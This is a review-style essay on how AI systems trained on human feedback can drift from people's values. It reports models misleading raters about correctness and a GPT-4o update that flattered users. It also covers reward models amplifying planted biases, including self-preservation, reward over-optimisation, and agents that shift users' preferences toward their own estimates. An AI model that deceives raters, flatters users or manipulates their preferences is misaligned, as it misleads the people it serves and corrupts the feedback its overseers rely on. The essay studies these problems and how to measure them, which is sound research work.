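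A study with real human raters by Wen and others (2024) found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead raters about whether answers to factual and coding questions are correct. Paid raters should be harder to target than users, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answers.

Deployed assistants often have information about their users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. This shows that models adapt to the user, but not that they look for susceptible people or that training on feedback taught them to.

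### A bias that comes with better answers

A model can also distort its feedback without influencing any rater. To train chatbots, people usually compare answers that the model itself wrote, and the data record which answer they preferred but not why. Suppose a model's best answers also promote a brand of shoes. Raters choose them for their quality, and the reward model learns to reward promoting the brand as well. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee call this effect alignment tampering (*Alignment Tampering*, 2026).

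To demonstrate this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, to give either good answers that mentioned "AI" or poor answers that didn't when a prompt contained "can you". GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. In 41.2% of pairs, only the best answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.12% only the worst did. A survey of human raters gave similar figures of 36.1% and 1.3%.

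When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the one with "AI" 77% of the time. Training against this reward model with PPO raised the share of answers that mentioned "AI" from 19% to nearly 100%. So did DPO, a method that learns directly from the comparisons. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised the share to 60%.

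Hahm and colleagues repeated the selection test with nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Nike and Coca-Cola, and a tendency towards self-preservation, and all nine grew. The bias grew even without the trigger phrase, but only when the biased answers were better than the others. When they were only slightly better, it still grew from 11% to 33%.

None of the defences they tried reduced the bias without also limiting gains in quality. Two reward models designed to resist reward hacking limited the bias to 59% and 67%, but the resulting answers beat the original model's in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. With a third such reward model, the answers won more than 90% of comparisons, but the bias reached 100%. Collecting new comparisons and refitting the reward model suppressed the bias by the fifth round but also slowed the improvement in quality. A method for detecting the problem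 from clusters of similar answers had a false-positive rate of 56%.

Hahm and colleagues built the link between bias and quality into their experiment, and they leave open whether it arises in normal training. One result makes it seem more plausible that the link could arise by accident. When only 5% of the comparisons linked the bias to the winning answer, selecting by reward amplified the bias about as much as with the original data. But the model didn't need to understand its training or try to affect it, so the experiment isn't evidence that models manipulate people.

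### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

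The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

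OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive signals from users.

This is good evidence that user ratings can push a real product towards flattery, but it isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI's account includes no results for the same update without the ratings signal, and no evidence that the model singled out susceptible people or changed anyone's standards. Users may simply have liked flattery already.

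### What recommender systems do to preferences

Researchers have run larger experiments on recommender systems, some with thousands of real users. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of the social network X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one, and paid them to use that feed for about seven weeks in 2023. In total, 4,965 people completed the study.

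Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, the share with a negative view of Ukraine's president rose from 33% to 41%. Party loyalty didn't change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the algorithm leading people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off.

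A deployed system can therefore change people's attitudes in ways that last after they stop using it. But the experiment doesn't show that the algorithm promoted these posts because changing users' attitudes made them more engaged. The shift could equally be a side effect of ranking posts by some other measure. On YouTube, by contrast, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found little effect.

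Users want some influence from a recommender. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) found in a field experiment on a film site that recommendations affected what people watched mainly by changing their beliefs about which films they would enjoy. The effect was strongest among less experienced viewers. This influence helps viewers if their new beliefs are accurate.

A recommender can also appear to change people's tastes when it has only discovered them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that showed a random group of users clips of celebrities telling them to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the system had been showing some users too few celebrity videos, and that it recommended more once the campaign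 revealed the demand. Someone who saw only the usage figures might conclude that the platform had created the taste.

### What observation cannot establish

Records from a deployed system show what people chose from what the system offered them. *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, from the research group CSSLab, points out that these records mix the algorithm's influence with users' own preferences. If someone watches more and more extreme videos, the recommender may have changed their taste or followed a change already under way.

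More data of the same kind may not help. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a person who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. Suppose an option turns out well 40% of the time, but the person mistakes half of its failures for successes. They see success in $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 70\%$ of cases. An unbiased person whose option succeeds 70% of the time will behave exactly the same way, so no one can tell the two apart from their choices alone, however many are recorded.

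An observer who can intervene may be better able to detect a person's biases. Confirmation bias makes people discount failures of an option they already believe in. Biechy and colleagues show that forcing the option to fail enough times in a row reveals this bias, because a biased person keeps choosing the option after an unbiased person would have given up on it. Few companies would want to run this test on their customers, and it can fail to detect biases that don't depend on the person's beliefs.

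Another approach is to predict, before releasing a recommender, how it will change people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model of users on their past choices and simulated how their preferences would develop under different recommenders. They scored each system's recommendations by the preferences users would have developed if the recommendations had been random. On this measure, a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement did 35% worse than a short-sighted one. However, the users were simulated, and the method has to assume how choices reflect preferences. Biechy and colleagues show that observation can't always establish this link.

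### When a robot should change someone's mind

In some tasks, the person has the wrong reward function and the robot has the right one. Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes built a robot for this situation in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (2019). It assumes that a partner who plays badly is reasoning well but has missed part of the goal. The robot considers versions of the true reward function with different parts missing and works out how a rational player would act under each. It then picks the version that best fits the partner's moves, finds the missing part that would help them most, and explains it.

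Tabrez and colleagues had 26 people each play a colour version of Sudoku together with the robot. When someone was about to place a block that would make the puzzle unsolvable, the robot interrupted. It told one group only that the move would lead to failure, and told the other which rule the move would eventually break. Eight of ten games failed without the explanation, compared with two of ten with it. A gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

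Hardly anyone would call the robot's behavior manipulation, even though it deliberately changed what people believed and did. It had the rules of the game, its explanations were true, and it gained from the puzzle being solved rather than from the player's approval. But the explanations were also persuasive. One participant trusted the robot because it gave reasons, while still believing that their own move had been right. False reasons might have been just as convincing, so compliance alone can't distinguish coaching from manipulation.

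The following measurements would help to do so.

| What to measure | Expected from coaching | Expected from manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who changes most | People who were mistaken | People who are easily persuaded |
| Results on new tasks without the agent | Better | No better, or worse |
| Views after people learn how the agent influenced them and what it gained | Mostly unchanged | Often reversed |
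| Behaviour when honest correction lowers the agent's rating | It still corrects people | It stops correcting them |

The last row is probably the most informative, because it tests the agent directly and doesn't depend on how people feel about having changed. Results on new tasks are useful only where someone can check the answer, as with Sudoku or household budgeting, but not with deciding whether to become a poet.

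### A trial with real people

Short chatbot conversations can shift people's moral judgements for two weeks, but this doesn't show whether training on approval teaches a chatbot to cause such shifts. A randomised trial could test this by having volunteers use an assistant for eight weeks on low-stakes problems with checkable answers, such as budgeting. The first group's assistant would be retrained every week on its own users' ratings. The second group's would be retrained on outside judges' ratings of the same kind of conversations, and those judges would never talk to the assistant. The third group's assistant would stay fixed.

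At the end, people from each group would rate answers from all three assistants without knowing which was which. Let $\bar R(a, p)$ be the average rating that people $p$ give to answers $a$. Write $a_0$ and $p_0$ for the fixed assistant's answers and its users, and $a_1$ and $p_1$ for those of the assistant trained on its own users' ratings. The difference in ratings then splits into two parts:

$$\bar R(a_1,p_1) - \bar R(a_0,p_0) = \underbrace{\bar R(a_1,p_0) - \bar R(a_0,p_0)}_{\text{more pleasing answers}} + \underbrace{\bar R(a_1,p_1) - \bar R(a_1,p_0)}_{\text{changed people}}.$$

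Suppose the fixed assistant's users rate its answers 3.5 out of 5 on average, while the other assistant's users rate its answers 4.3. If the fixed assistant's users rate the other assistant's newer answers 4.0, then 0.5 of the 0.8-point difference comes from the answers and 0.3 from changes in the other assistant's users.

That 0.3 could still reflect good teaching. To check, all participants would also rate the same set of answers before and after the trial, including flattering answers that are wrong and blunt ones that are right. Some participants' assistants would be trained on their own ratings, and others' on ratings from outside judges. If the first group shifted more towards the flattering answers, training on users' approval would be the likely cause.

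To look for targeting, the researchers would first measure each volunteer's susceptibility, for example by how often they abandon a correct answer after a confident but wrong suggestion, and hide the scores from the assistants. Later they would send each assistant identical requests, preceded by different volunteers' conversation histories, and check whether it endorsed more mistakes when the history came from a susceptible volunteer.

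The experiment would need about 1,570 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, slightly smaller than the shift on X. If only 2% of people were susceptible, each group would contain about 31 of them, so the researchers would need to use the initial test to recruit more. They would also have to stop harmful replies from reaching volunteers while still counting them as results. The assistant would then not receive some of the ratings it might otherwise exploit. Finding no effect would not rule out slower changes, since people may use the same assistant for years.

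## Whether a repeatedly revised reward stays close to a person's values

An agent that never tampers with its reward or manipulates anyone can still end up pursuing the wrong goal. Its reward function may drift, meaning that the gap between the implemented function and the person's values grows over time. Designers revise the function to keep this gap small, but this works only if feedback narrows the gap faster than errors and changes widen it. The cleaning robot and its owner can illustrate the four main causes of drift.

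| Cause | Example | Effect of more feedback of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy or biased feedback | The owner scores some rooms carelessly, and scores every room higher when the robot is polite | Averages out the carelessness but not the bias |
| A reward model pushed beyond its data | The robot pushes clutter under the bed, and the model has never seen such a room | Corrects the model once the owner rates such rooms |
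| Real change in the person | The owner has a baby and now cares more about clean floors than tidy shelves | Lets the model catch up after a delay |
| Change the agent brought about | Months of quick tidying lower the owner's standards | Makes the model follow the lowered standards |

### What the ratings leave open

A reward model pushed beyond its data is the easiest of these problems to detect, because its predictions disagree with new ratings. The other causes can all produce the same ratings. Suppose the owner's average score for a quick tidy rises from 2 to 5 over a year. Let $v_t$ be what a quick tidy is really worth to the owner in month $t$, and $b_t$ the bias in the score. The robot observes only

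$$y_t = v_t + b_t + \text{noise}.$$

The owner may now value a quick tidy 3 points more, or may have the same values as before but mark more generously. Both explanations give the same total score, so a longer record of scores wouldn't help tell them apart. The scores, like YouTube viewing records, also couldn't show whether a real change in values would have happened without the system.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Moral Change or Noise?*. In three to five sessions spread over up to two weeks, 404 participants chose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Some based their choices on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. A system that allocates kidneys should ignore this change if they had become tired and stopped weighing everything, but follow it if they had worked out what mattered to them. The 60 choices in each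 session were seldom enough to tell why a particular person had changed. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

### A one-number model of tracking

A simple model shows how these causes combine. It is only an illustration, in which the person's value is a single number $v_t$ that moves by $d$ each round. The person reports this value with a constant bias $b$, and the agent moves its estimate $m_t$ a fraction $k$ of the way towards each report:

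$$m_{t+1} = m_t + k\,(v_t + b - m_t), \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + d.$$

Let $g_t = v_t - m_t$ be the gap between the value and the estimate. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

$$g_{t+1} = (1-k)\,g_t + d - kb.$$

The gap stops changing when $g_{t+1} = g_t$, which happens at

$$g = \frac{d}{k} - b.$$

With $k = 0.2$, $d = 0.05$ and no bias, the estimate settles 0.25 behind the person's actual value, which is five rounds' worth of change. If the person under-reports by 0.1, so that $b = -0.1$, the gap settles at 0.35. More feedback doesn't shrink it, because every new report has the same bias. A bias of +0.25 would remove the gap, so an agent can look accurate because two errors cancel.

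A larger $k$ shortens the lag but lets more noise into the estimate. If each report contains independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance $V$ of the estimate settles where $V = (1-k)^2 V + k^2\sigma^2$, so

$$V = \frac{k}{2-k}\,\sigma^2.$$

The table shows the trade-off for unbiased reports with $d = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. The last column is the squared lag plus the variance.

| $k$ | Lag | Variance from noise | Mean squared error |
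|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.013 | 0.263 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.028 | 0.090 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.044 | 0.072 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.250 | 0.253 |

The best value here is about 0.3, but finding it requires knowing how much of the variation in the reports is noise and how much is real change.

The model can also include the agent's influence on the person. Suppose that in each round the person moves a fraction $c$ of the gap towards the agent's estimate, perhaps because they get used to what the agent does. The gap then settles at $(d - kb)/(k + c)$. With no bias and $c = 0.2$, it falls from 0.25 to 0.125. The agent appears to track the person twice as well, but it learns no faster than before, and half of the movement that closes the gap is now the person's.

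### How steady people's judgements are

Some of the variation in people's answers is noise. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same kidney questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People changed their answers about 1% of the time when one patient was clearly the better candidate, and 10–18% of the time when opinion was divided. The larger study by Keswani and colleagues found a similar range of 6–20%, with more changes on harder questions.

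Judgements of chatbot answers may be less steady. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer in only 51 of 75 cases (68%). Suppose their tastes didn't change and each choice independently went against their settled preference with probability $e$. Two choices would then disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, so the observed disagreement rate of 32% implies $e = 0.2$. Even a perfect model of their preferences would then predict only 80% of their choices. The sample is small, and agreement was higher for strong preferences (74%) than for slight ones (59%).

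Averaging many raters' scores cancels their errors only if the errors don't tend in the same direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give evidence that the errors sometimes do. They compared the scores the same person gave to identical or very similar material in two public datasets. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 at different times. In a dataset about harmful requests, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't establish that the consistent raters were right. Someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the difference.

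Over longer periods, people's general wishes seem fairly stable. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, went back to 530 people who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI systems to behave. About 22 months later, 92% agreed that their description still fitted, although the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. But people may readily agree with their own words, and nearly half made changes, mostly small ones. A general description can also stay accurate while someone's taste in particular answers changes.

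The same participants' ratings may contain a lasting bias. More flattering answers got higher scores, even after Kirk and colleagues controlled for length. Models fine-tuned on the group's earlier ratings were more sycophantic than the other models, by half a point on a ten-point scale. If people wouldn't endorse this preference on reflection, it acts like $b$ in the tracking model, and collecting more of the same ratings won't remove it.

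Specific preferences appear to change more often, and sometimes suddenly. In *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), 160 people completed seven surveys over 13 weeks. In each survey, they named a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 such events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The figure excludes delayed and cancelled events, so there is no baseline for how often ratings move that far without an event.

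An agent that averages its feedback adapts slowly to a sudden change in a person's values. In the tracking model with $k = 0.2$, each round removes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the agent needs 11 rounds to close 90% of the original gap.

### Separating values from mistakes

An agent that could predict everything a person would ever do could not work out what the person values from those predictions alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the person's reward function and the planner $p$ turns it into behaviour, including the person's biases and mistakes. The agent observes only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. For any reward function, some planner would produce exactly this policy.

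Suppose the robot's owner always chooses a quick tidy. At least three pairs fit this behaviour.

| Planner | Reward function | Resulting choice |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | Prefers a quick tidy | Quick tidy |
| Picks the worst option | Prefers a thorough clean | Quick tidy |
| Picks a quick tidy out of habit, whatever the rewards | Values both equally | Quick tidy |

Some ambiguities about rewards are harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which behaviour is best. Other ambiguities disappear if the agent can watch a rational person in enough different environments. But watching the owner in more environments can't rule out a reversed planner paired with a reversed reward function, because that pair produces the same behaviour in every environment. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, the "no free lunch" theorem about corrupt rewards therefore applies here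 too.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because the absurd explanations are among the simplest. Describing a person as wanting to do exactly what they do takes little more than a description of their behaviour. Reversing a sensible explanation adds only two minus signs. A realistic explanation must describe each bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are simple, given a reasonable programming language, but they can only argue informally that the realistic ones are complex, because nobody has a formal definition of "realistic".

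Asking people what they value doesn't avoid the problem in principle, since their answers are also behaviour. An agent therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about people's values or about what counts as a mistake that it can't derive from observation. People evidently share many such assumptions, because they often agree about who is being irrational. Researchers have tried several:

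- People are noisily rational, as in the Boltzmann formula. This fixes the planner, but it turns every repeated mistake into a preference. Someone who tries to quit smoking and keeps failing appears to want to smoke.
- People have certain known biases, such as favouring immediate rewards. The algorithm estimates the strength of each bias together with the reward function, but it will misread any bias that its designers left out.
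- People make the same kinds of mistakes on tasks with known goals as they do when pursuing their own. Researchers can then learn the planner from the first kind of task and use it to interpret the second.

If people say they regret a choice or explain why they made it, the agent can also separate some mistakes from preferences, provided it assumes that considered statements are more reliable than impulsive choices. This assumption seems reasonable for food orders, but it is less reasonable if the agent helped write the explanation.

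The assumptions have to be accurate as well as sensible. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* identified which errors in the model of a person leave the inferred reward function intact. Its sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concluded that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function. For example, suppose someone prefers an hour's rest today to a benefit that arrives in 50 days. An algorithm that assumes they discount the future by 1% a day infers that the benefit is worth less than 1.7 hours of rest to them. If it assumes 3% a day, the limit is 4.6 hours.

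### Whether retraining cures over-optimisation

Identifying a nearly correct reward function at the start would not be enough if training then exploited its small errors, as happened with the frozen Atari reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this pattern, in which scores rise while quality falls, "reward over-optimisation".

Selecting the highest-scoring answer can by itself create a gap between score and quality. Suppose the quality of answers follows a bell curve, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same spread. On average, error then accounts for half of the amount by which a high score exceeds the mean. The best-scoring of 16 answers scores on average about 2.5 standard deviations of quality above the mean, but its quality is only about 1.25 above. For the best of 1,000 answers, the figures are about 4.6 and 2.3. Quality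 still rises in this example, but the gap between score and quality grows. If extreme errors are more common than extreme quality, choosing from more answers finds mostly errors, and the gain in quality disappears.

Developers often respond by retraining the reward model on people's ratings of the latest answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how well this works over four rounds. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters, so the "true" score could always be computed. In each round, this model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a much smaller reward model learned from the comparisons, and a language model was trained to score well on the smaller model.

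Retraining greatly reduced over-optimisation. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the language model had moved far from its starting point, but by the fourth it stayed positive over the same distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, however, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every design that Wolf and colleagues tried.

Reward models trained on all the comparisons collected so far did much better than those trained on only the latest ones or a sample. Restarting the language model from its original state in each round was also much safer. A model that had already learned to exploit its reward often failed to recover with further training, even with a better reward model. A designer who keeps revising the reward of a deployed agent without resetting its policy may face the same difficulty.

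The simulated raters in this experiment never changed their minds. Keeping every old comparison was the best defence against over-optimisation that Wolf and colleagues found, but it makes it harder to follow a person whose values change. In the tracking model, an agent that gives equal weight to all past reports falls further behind the person's values in every round. With $d = 0.05$, it is about 1.0 behind after 40 rounds, compared with 0.25 for the agent that uses $k = 0.2$. Designers might keep old comparisons about matters that don't change, such as whether a program runs, and discount old comparisons about taste.

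### Learning from people who change

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) adapts DPO, which trains a language model directly on comparisons, by giving recent comparisons more weight. Ordinary DPO weights old and new comparisons equally, so it treats a change in preferences as noise in the labels. In one experiment with gradual simulated drift, the adapted method was over 10% more accurate than ordinary DPO, and it matched ordinary DPO when preferences didn't change. But it gives extra weight to any recent change in the comparisons, including a new bias or a change that the agent caused.

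A robot that works with someone in person may be able to notice a change in their goal immediately instead of averaging over many rounds. The robot in *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) takes turns with a person on tasks such as cooking, and keeps a probability for each goal on a known list. It watches for actions that rule out most of the goals. If such an action conflicts with the goal it had inferred, the robot infers that the person has switched goals and changes how it helps. However, if someone picks up the wrong ingredient by mistake, the robot may infer that they have switched recipes.

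The repeated assistance game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues analyse avoids the lag because the person acts on their current preference before each response. The assistant learns how to read the person's actions and doesn't need to store an estimate of what they want. This works only if the person gives a fresh signal each time. An assistant that acts for weeks without one has to rely on its old estimate, and it can do lasting harm if some of its actions can't be undone. Mayer (2024) studies this combination in *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal*.

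Language models often miss changes that a person would notice. Li and colleagues built six-month conversation histories for simulated users whose preferences changed after life events. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to want direct advice, but mentions only the new job. Each test question had five possible replies, and when a preference had changed, one of the wrong replies usually matched the old preference.

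All 25 models in the main test chose the outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors had been evenly spread, but on average only slightly more often (29% of errors instead of 25%). Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, read only the relevant conversations and correctly answered 27% and 58% of 200 questions about changed preferences. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, accuracy rose to 49% and 69%. The questions were fair, since human annotators who saw the old preference and the event usually picked the intended new one. An assistant could presumably get much of this improvement by asking its user a short question after a major life event.

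### What a long-run test would have to measure

Testing whether the implemented reward function stays close to the person's values requires a measure of the distance between them. Comparing raw scores won't work, because adding 10 to every score changes the numbers but leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Wolf and colleagues put the scores on a common scale, then compare the distributions of the two functions' scores using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. Unlike a comparison of averages, this can reveal differences among the highest scores, which most influence what an optimiser does.

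However, the statistic ignores which answer received which score. If half the answers are good and half are bad, a reward function that scores them correctly and one that reverses every score produce the same distribution of scores, so the measured distance between them is zero.

Regret is closer to what designers care about. Here it means the return, measured by the person's values, that the agent loses by training on the implemented reward function instead of one that matches those values. It is zero if the two reward functions differ only in ways that don't affect how well the agent serves the person. But researchers can't compute regret for real people, because they would need to know those people's values.

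One solution is to assign people a goal, such as planning meals for a fictional household, and change the household's budget or dietary needs on dates unknown to the agent. Researchers could then calculate the regret exactly and count how many rounds the agent took to recover from each change. This would measure how well an agent follows a change, but not how people's own values develop. Studying that would also require separating the causes of drift.

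| Cause | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Noise | Answers to identical questions, repeated within and between sessions |
| Bias | Answers to the same question in different words, and quick ratings compared with careful judgements made once the results are known |
| A reward model pushed beyond its data | New ratings of the agent's latest behaviour, kept out of training and compared with the model's predictions |
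| Real change in the person | Life events, people's reasons for changing, and changes among people who use an assistant that never updates |
| Change the agent brought about | The difference between those people and others randomly assigned to an assistant that keeps learning |

The participants would have to be real people. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and actual conversations and asked it to rank four chatbots as that person would. It picked the person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Newer models may be better at this, but someone would have to check them against people whose values had changed.

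The test would also have to run for a long time. If developers updated the reward function monthly with $k = 0.2$, the effect of the starting point would take 11 months to shrink by 90%. Throughout, the researchers should record how far the person's values have moved as well as the gap between those values and the reward. Otherwise, an agent that pulls people towards its own estimate would appear to track them well.
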